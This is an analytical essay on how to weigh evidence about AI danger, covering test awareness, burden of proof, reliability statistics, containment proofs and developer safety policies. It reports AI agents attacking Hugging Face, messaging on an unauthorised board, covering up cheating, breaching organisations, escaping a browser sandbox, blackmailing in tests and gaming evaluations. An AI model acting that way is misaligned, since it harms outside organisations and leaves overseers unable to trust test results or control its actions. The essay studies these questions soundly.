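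These findings don't give evaluators a figure to put in the formula, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. The detection rate also depends on the behaviour being tested. A test of whether a model can write working malicious code should be fairly robust unless the model deliberately underperforms. A test of whether it *would* use such code without permission is less robust, since the model only has to refrain while it is being watched.

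Models don't always behave well when they recognise a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking skills, and METR concluded in its August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. They were evidently treating the situation as a test, and did more damage as a result. Evaluators therefore can't assume that models always hide bad behaviour when they know they are being tested, but they need to estimate how often this happens before they can say how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe.

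### "No AI catastrophe has happened, so the danger is not real"

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is strong evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now, but weak evidence against most warnings, which concern systems that nobody has built yet. For example, someone might give AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and think that if it does, there was only a 2% chance of it happening by 2026. The lack of a catastrophe so far would multiply the odds by 0.98, lowering that person's estimate from 20% to 19.7%.

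A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes a version of the argument based on AI's track record. In this version, safety advocates worried about systems that took 10^23 calculations to train, then about systems that took 10^24, and both turned out to be safe. We would see the same apparently failed predictions if AI became dangerous at some unknown level that no system had yet reached. Similarly, a shelf that has held every book so far could hold many more or break under the next one.

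Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes dangerous, and a 5% chance that it first becomes dangerous at each of the next ten increases in size. After three safe increases, she should lower her estimate of the chance that AI ever becomes dangerous from 50% to about 41%. But she should raise her estimate for the next increase from 5% to about 5.9%, because only seven increases remain at which it could happen. On these assumptions, the optimist is right to find the record reassuring overall, but the pessimist is also right not to relax about the next system.

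The columnist Ross Douthat argues that the absence of a catastrophe makes it harder to persuade people that AI is dangerous. People usually restrain a technology after they have seen what it does, and the treaties banning nuclear tests came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those who warn about AI have many uncertain scenarios but no such demonstration. Douthat accepts that this doesn't make them wrong, and that the uncertainty might itself be a reason for fear.

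### "Nobody has shown it is safe, so it is dangerous"

People who fear AI can make the same mistake. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten describes two opposite defaults: assuming that the risk is zero until someone demonstrates it, and assuming that a system is risky until someone shows that it is safe. Anyone who uses either default to decide what to believe is assuming an answer instead of estimating the risk.

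A missing proof of safety is stronger evidence of danger when the maker of a safe product could easily have provided one. Suppose that in an established industry 95% of safe products can pass an agreed test, compared with 10% of dangerous ones. If a product fails, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05). No comparable test exists for the most powerful AI systems. If developers could prove safety for only 2% of safe systems, and would wrongly seem to prove it for 1% of dangerous ones, a missing proof would multiply the odds by only about 1.01, because nearly all systems would lack a proof whether they were safe or not.

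If a company runs a well-understood test and refuses to publish the result, outsiders may reasonably suspect that the result was bad, since companies usually want people to know about good results.

None of this counts against a rule that forbids release until a developer meets a safety standard, because such a rule places a burden on action, not belief. The precautionary principle in its usual form places the same kind of burden on anyone who wants to do something that may harm the public. ICAR notes that the extreme version, which bans every new product until someone has proved it safe, is the easiest to refute.

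### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023) that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He called extinction through AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that people should "take the plunge".

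Alexander accused Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He couldn't find a good version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible versions. To test them, he imagined that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

1. *Hardly anything kills humanity, so without a strong argument the estimate should stay very low.* Nobody has a record of what alien starships do, and Alexander thinks the same is true of AI that is smarter than people. The low rate for inventions depends on the choice of reference class.
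2. *There are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them.* The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead. But anyone can lower the chance of death by thinking up more harmless stories, so counting stories can't be the way to estimate it.
3. *Whatever nobody can prove has a probability of zero.* This is the mistake of the doctors in his covid example.

Alexander's replies to the second and third are convincing. One can add an example to his reply to the second. If there are a hundred possible outcomes, all equally likely, and thirty end in extinction, each outcome has only a 1% chance, but the chance of extinction is 30%. Cowen's remark that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" is therefore compatible with a high total risk.

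Alexander's rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and illustrates this with a sentence made of nonsense words. The rule fails when the statements have content. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Total uncertainty therefore doesn't support a figure of 50% any better than it supports a figure near zero. Alexander doesn't use the rule to reach his estimate of 33%, which he says came from long thought about the question.

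### Cowen's side

Alexander's summary leaves out some of what Cowen wrote. Cowen called his position "radical agnosticism", supported work on alignment, and had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. He also considered the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was about to end in any case. In his view, people could either get the benefits of AI or face the upheaval without them.

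Cowen's argument is about what to do, and it doesn't claim that everything will be fine. It has a gap, because even if great changes are coming anyway, people may still be able to choose how fast to build AI. Cowen fills the gap with further claims, including that AI can help with other existential risks, that waiting would let China shape the technology, and that international cooperation isn't available. In March 2026 he was still making a similar case in a Free Press column, whose summary says that America's enemies won't slow down.

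Some of these claims concern the near future, which Cowen thinks people can predict to some extent. His claim about existential risk is harder to reconcile with his agnosticism. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) reprinted, he says that AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, but that nobody has a scientific way to measure which it does. If nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, it is hard to see how he can know that they are favourable on balance.

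His best point is that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about an open future. If people would find plausible stories of doom whether or not doom was coming, finding them is weak evidence that it is. This is a good reason to discount one's own alarm after a long discussion, but a weaker objection to a particular experimental result.

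Cowen also uses two arguments from absence. He says that pessimists lack the extensive peer-reviewed research that supports warnings about climate change, and that the risk of doom doesn't show up in market prices. The lack of research is a fair reason to distrust precise estimates, but it would be evidence that the danger is small only if researchers had looked hard for the danger and journals had been willing to publish what they found.

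The argument from prices depends on what markets would do if catastrophe were likely. Cowen expects an intermediate period in which a believer could profit by betting on falling and unstable prices, and notes that few experienced traders make that bet. Matthew Yglesias replied in his newsletter Slow Boring in September 2026 that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend betting on a rapid rise in the whole stock market, because they expect AI to advance quickly. If they are right, prices could rise until shortly before a disaster. Calm markets are decent evidence that most traders don't expect a slow and visible collapse, but markets would probably be about as calm before a sudden one.

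### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In a 2023 article that Price quotes, the *Washington Post* called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments. Three years later, the evidence of danger is no longer all theoretical. In March, Krueger (2026) claimed in *Rogue AI is already here* that the danger had arrived, and the largest incident came four months later.

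METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents also violated instructions and covered up cheating. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

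A few months without a reported incident are weak evidence that nothing has happened, because attacks can take time to discover. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 15 July, its managers could have said truthfully that they had no evidence of their agents attacking anyone. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, more than three months before the public heard of them.

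People disagree about what caused the incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that the agents are still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. The second claim is plausible, since OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. If the agents did something their handlers neither wanted nor noticed, the handlers did not have much control over them at the time. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and adds that software can do terrible damage without any. If an agent lost a bank's customers' money, the harm would be the same whether or not the agent had desires.

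The incidents support some claims about danger much more strongly than others.

| Claim | What the incidents show |
|---|---|
| AI agents can break into real systems without authorisation | They have done so |
| Developers' test environments reliably contain their agents | False for the environments involved |
| Developers quickly notice when containment fails | False in at least one case |
| Agents have goals of their own that they pursue against people | Disputed; the agents were working on tasks that people had set |
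| AI will cause human extinction | Slight support at most |

For the last row to happen, an AI would need a means of killing everyone, a reason to use it, and enough time before people stopped it, and nobody saw these in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the RAND study of three possible routes to extinction found that all of them needed human action and faced serious obstacles. A break-in at a software company has little bearing on those obstacles.

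Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, holds both views. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written two months after the attack, Marcus (2026) says that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likewise dismisses the percentages as figures nobody has a framework for calculating, but takes seriously the reports of agents that cheat and do things their makers didn't intend.

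These critics can't treat the incidents as completely irrelevant to extinction if they would have found a clean record reassuring. Suppose someone thinks serious break-ins by 2026 were 90% likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 60% likely if it isn't. If there had been none, her odds of catastrophe would have fallen to a quarter of what they were (0.1 divided by 0.4). Because there were some, she must multiply her odds by 1.5. An estimate of 20% becomes about 27%, and one of 0.12%, the median among the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, becomes 0.18%.

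Those two figures are invented, and the true factor may be closer to 1. In July, OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they had done. An incident in which a developer found out but could not stop its agents would justify a larger factor, because it would be much stronger evidence about whether people can recover from a failure.

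## Proving a negative and the testability of claims about AI danger

It is possible to prove a negative. Anyone can prove that there is no milk in the fridge by looking inside. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project showed that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Yet a developer may answer that nobody can prove a negative when critics ask it to show that its AI will do no harm, and sceptics sometimes say the same when asked to show that AI won't wipe out humanity.

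The philosopher Steven Hales, in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), notes that a law of logic is itself a negative: no statement is both true and false. In the text that Skeptic magazine published, he also argues that unicorns never existed, because they would have left fossils and there are none. A believer can reply that the fossils may still turn up. Hales answers that arguments from observation never give certainty about anything, positive or negative. People who had seen only white swans thought all swans were white until someone found black ones in Australia. Prospect's *Grayling's question* similarly reserves watertight proof for mathematics and logic, and treats proof elsewhere as enough evidence to make rejecting the conclusion irrational.

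By that standard, people prove negatives every day. It is easy to prove that there is no milk in the fridge because a fridge is small, but much harder to prove that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe, because that claim covers every system, everywhere, for all time.

### What a single case can settle

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out an asymmetry between universal claims, which cover every case, and existence claims, which are true if there is at least one. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans verifies it, since the next may be black. A single black swan also verifies "there is a black swan somewhere", but an unsuccessful search doesn't refute it, because the bird may be where nobody has looked.

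"No AI system will ever cause a catastrophe" is a universal claim, and its negation, "some AI system will eventually cause a catastrophe," is an existence claim. Pessimists can correctly object that no record of safe systems, however long, would verify the first claim. Optimists can correctly object that nothing could refute the second, because a catastrophe could always happen later. Only a catastrophe could settle the matter, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record the result.

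Formal definitions of alignment are often universal too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) counts a program as aligned only if it behaves acceptably on every possible input. One violation therefore refutes the claim that a system is aligned, while a million acceptable answers still leave infinitely many inputs untested.

An existence claim becomes still harder to test if its defender explains away every failed search. Carl Sagan imagined a man who says that a dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor sees nothing, the man says the dragon is invisible. She suggests spreading flour on the floor to show its footprints, but he says the dragon floats. She suggests using a heat sensor to detect its fire, but he says the fire is cold. None of her tests could then distinguish his garage from one without a dragon.

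### Limits that make both claims testable

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A useful claim of dependability must therefore be explicit about what it covers. Both sides of the AI debate can make their claims this explicit by specifying the system, setting, time period and probability.

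| Limit | A claim of safety | A claim of danger |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of a bank's AI assistant | At least one of the five most capable models on sale |
| Setting | Answering the bank's customers | Doing ordinary work for a company |
| Time | During 2027 | Before the end of 2028 |
| Probability | Reveals another customer's details in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | Has a 90% chance of copying itself to an outside computer without permission |

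The bank can check a large sample of conversations. If no model has copied itself by the end of 2028, whoever gave a 90% chance that one would was probably wrong about something important.

These limits have a drawback, because a narrow claim can be true while the broad one is false. The bank's figures are weak evidence about version 5, or about the same model in a laboratory that handles viruses. A pessimist whose predicted date passes can also set a later one. She may be right to, since an event can happen later than predicted, but she should trust the reasoning behind her first date less than she did.

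Attaching a probability to a claim makes it testable when the event repeats, but helps much less when the claim is about a single event. Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. A decade without a catastrophe would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11, because the first person gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%. Any useful test requires earlier events to which the two assign very different probabilities. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent weeks looking for such events and found few.

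### What 3,000 clean trials support

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 test conversations and its assistant never reveals anyone's details. If the assistant fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

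(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million |

If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the bank would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations. The bank can't conclude from this alone that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on the prior. If one conversation had gone wrong, the 0.1% bound would have risen to about 0.16%.

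A bound of 0.1% is good enough for some purposes but too weak for others. With a million customer conversations a year, it still allows nearly 1,000 leaks. A failure that must never happen requires a much lower bound. To have a 99% chance of getting through a billion actions without one, a system needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion, and by the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

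Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the classic account of this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. One of their examples was the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This isn't excessive, because even at that rate, they wrote, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

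They calculated that an observer who has watched a program run for some time without failing, and has no other information, should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, she must first watch a billion hours of perfect operation, about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but then most of her confidence would come from those beliefs. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe before testing that the program can run that long.

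Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that show up often are removed first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

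A developer's good record doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession still gives it a 1 in 12 chance of failing to do so next time. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that affect its reliability.

They concluded that engineers might well build a system as reliable as required, but wouldn't know it until people had used the system for a very long time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found the message still valid, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubt became whether the test set-up and the means of judging the results could be trusted. AI developers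 who use one model to grade another's answers have the same difficulty. If the grader doesn't recognise a certain kind of failure, increasing the number of trials from 3,000 to three million won't reveal it.

Engineers can also design systems so that safety doesn't depend on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. An AI developer can do something similar by limiting what a system can access, as long as the limits don't depend on the system's good behaviour.

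### How deployment breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the failure rate stays the same. Deployment can break all three assumptions.

If the bank's staff wrote 30 basic conversations and varied the names and amounts to make 3,000, they may have run little more than 30 independent trials. The bound would then be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

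Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the conditions it runs under. The same operating system can run well at one site and badly at another, and they knew of no way to use results from one set of conditions to predict reliability in another. A bank that tests its assistant on polite questions in English learns little about how it will handle angry customers who write in Polish and attach photographs. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. Suppose only one message in a billion makes the assistant reveal a password. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, but once a thief finds and publishes that message, the failure can happen every minute.

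An AI system may also change between testing and use. Its developer may update it or give it access to new tools, and it may store notes from earlier tasks. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which lowers the chance of detecting bad behaviour.

### What a proof could show

Since testing can't support a claim about every input, some people hope for a mathematical proof. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that a complete one is impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

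1. Suppose there were a perfect checker, which could read any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program and run it in isolation, where it can do no harm. Then write a larger program that runs this one and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The larger program harms people exactly when the smaller one finishes. By examining the larger program, the checker would therefore reveal whether the smaller one ever stops.
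4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program. So the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must handle *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can see it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues agree that people can predict whether some programs stop. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about their paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem.

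To connect the theorem with AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program in principle, but people mostly do things for reasons that others can partly understand. Alfonseca and colleagues think that an AI restricted from running arbitrary programs couldn't help with problems as hard as epidemics and poverty, but that is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

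The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes returns "I don't know". A regulator could reject every system the checker fails to clear. This would block some harmless systems, but the regulator would never approve one that the checker had not proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires controls to stop harmful actions *and* allow all others. Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers has already accepted that some harmless systems will not be approved.

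Particular programs can still be extremely hard to check. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes simple machines with only five internal states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the question for all five-state machines in 2024, decades after mathematicians began studying them. So a question with no general solution may have an answer in each case that matters, but finding it may take longer than a company is willing to wait. CSER accepts that real AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice.

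*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but that engineers could build aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Safety would then come from the design rather than from an inspection afterwards. Developers of today's leading models instead train them on data and then try to find out how they behave.

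Guaranteed safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. For example, engineers might prove that an AI in charge of a city's water pumps always keeps the chlorine within safe limits. If their model leaves out a pipe that a builder connected last year, people may fall ill even though the proof is valid.

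Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce errors in proofs, but not mismatches between the description and the world. Such mismatches should be manageable for water pumps, since engineers understand pipes well. To prove that an AI will never harm anyone, the description would also have to cover how people react to what the AI tells them and what others might build with its help. A guarantee for a limited task is therefore much more realistic than a guarantee against catastrophe in general.

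### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

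They ask for a theory that has passed some test, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be an unreasonable demand. The book is about what current training methods produce, so it should predict something about current models. If it makes testable predictions only about superintelligence, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

"Functionally" is an important qualification because the claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense. The book's title is a universal claim, so a single superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. But the only direct test is to build one and see whether anyone survives.

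Yudkowsky and Soares cite current models, including some that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this is like suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office.

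The comparison is weaker than it looks. People are right to trust the colleague because they know a great deal about people who bake, and hardly any of them are poisoners. Nobody has similar experience with very capable AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why bad behaviour should count for more than good behaviour. They could argue that blackmail is more surprising than politeness because developers train models not to blackmail people. That argument is reasonable, though less so when researchers have designed a test to provoke blackmail.

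Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the theory is untestable. They say it "would most naturally predict" that AI would plot to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it doing so. If this counts against the theory, the theory is testable. Their better complaint is about how its defenders behave. They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how easily developers would get language models to act in a friendly way, then said their views had been compatible with this all along. If that is accurate, Yudkowsky and Soares explained away the evidence much as Sagan's man explains away the flour test for his invisible dragon.

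Several readers replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that some dangers follow logically from what a future system could do, and may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts only observations as evidence, but the premises of a logical argument still need support. Another reader thought the dispute over "alien" preferences was irrelevant, since a superintelligent human with merely selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

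A third reader denied that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their instructions. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Engineers with no view about extinction already expected this kind of failure, so predicting it did little to support his theory.

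Barnett and colleagues also have a forecast to defend. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and they think people will use that time to find and correct its faults. As evidence, they say that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Both sides could say in advance what evidence would count against their views. Supporters of the book might predict that more capable models will disobey more often when they think nobody is watching, despite developers' efforts, and specify a rate and a year. Barnett and colleagues might predict the opposite result on the same test.

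### Models that leave out what matters

Researchers could also study the danger with simplified mathematical models or simulations, as engineers do with bridges. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether any such model could be informative about the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist's rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

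Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't show which of them is right, however exact it is in other ways. The paper then takes a typical argument for extinction risk from AI and works out what a model would need to test each step.

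| Step in the argument | What the model needs | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things like happiness and harm must not be basic elements of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can alter or dismantle nearly everything | A virtual conference centre full of fixed objects |
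| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| A powerful AI would get round any restrictions | The AI can use other agents, copy itself, break the restrictions or do something its designer didn't foresee | A model of the earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and for a rigorous result, experts must be able to work out the best strategies in it. Some versions of poker are simple enough for that, but the real world, which meets all the other conditions, is far too complicated. Each requirement makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting them all would be too complex for rigorous study. Experiments are the alternative, but they might involve building ever more powerful AI, which is dangerous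 if the hypothesis is true. The risk might therefore be "invisible" to current science whether or not it is real.

"Might" is the right word because the paper doesn't prove that no manageable model exists. It also accepts that researchers may be able to study parts of the problem separately. People can test whether an AI model resists being switched off, for example, without simulating the whole earth. The paper's hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable.

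The conditions set out by Kovarik and colleagues rule out careless evidence on both sides. A simulation in which AI never harms anyone is not evidence of safety if nothing in it represents harm, nor is it evidence of danger if an AI wipes out humanity by pressing a button marked "harm". If they are right, a critic who won't take the danger seriously without a rigorous model has set a standard that even a true warning would fail. But the lack of such a model is not an extra reason to expect extinction.

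## Who must show what before an AI system is trained or released

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide whether to release it long before anyone knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. AI companies have written rules for such decisions, and their critics have demanded stricter ones. These rules set a burden of proof for taking an action rather than for holding a belief about AI risk.

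The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company tests 100 models to see whether they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Five clearly could, 60 clearly couldn't, and the results for the other 35 are ambiguous. The company would add safeguards to five models if it had to show danger first, but to 40 if it had to add them wherever it hadn't ruled out danger. If three of the 35 are in fact dangerous, the first rule leaves those three without safeguards, while the second restricts 32 harmless models. The choice of rule matters more as tests become less informative, because more results are then ambiguous.

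### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can reach a High or Critical capability level in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. Similarly, in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Under that policy, the company starts preparing without waiting for evidence that a model is dangerous.

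A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Each team therefore had to show that its own work was secure enough before that work could resume.

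By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra *was* Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

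OpenAI had tightened its controls more than three weeks before it reached this conclusion. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have had the same abilities during those weeks with weaker protection. If the later tests had led to the opposite conclusion, the company would have delayed some of its work unnecessarily, a risk it accepted in August. This single case, in which the precaution turned out to be justified, can't show how often such precautions would be justified.

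### What counts as enough protection

OpenAI rates a model Critical based on what it can do. Before releasing such a model, the company must also decide that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, and it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI gave two main kinds of evidence. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the July attack on Hugging Face, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

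These are large improvements, but "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. An outsider can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would also have passed, or how much the company relied on its other protections to handle the 8.5% of requests Astra didn't refuse. The trap test results are encouraging, but a model may avoid a trap because it recognises it as one. OpenAI had also learned in July that its tests could miss problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company paused access while it wrote new tests.

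One of OpenAI's internal rules is much more exact. Automated monitors watch models as they use tools during training and testing. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The pause doesn't require proof that the model did anything wrong. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and false alarms will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a short pause does much less harm than a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would.

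Applying the same reasoning to a whole training run is more expensive. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it linked its new caution to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

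### Anthropic's promise to pause

A burden of proof has little effect if nothing happens when the developer fails to meet it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) listed commitments, found in companies' policies, to halt development if a dangerous capability appeared before the right protections were ready. Anthropic had made such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable.

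Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Inadequate safeguards were enough to stop development under the old promise, but the decision now also depends on Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which is unrelated to the model's safety.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and several less careful ones continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous systems from worse developers. OpenAI described the same problem in November, when it said it had paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But a promise that lapses when competition is close stops applying when companies have the most reason to hurry.

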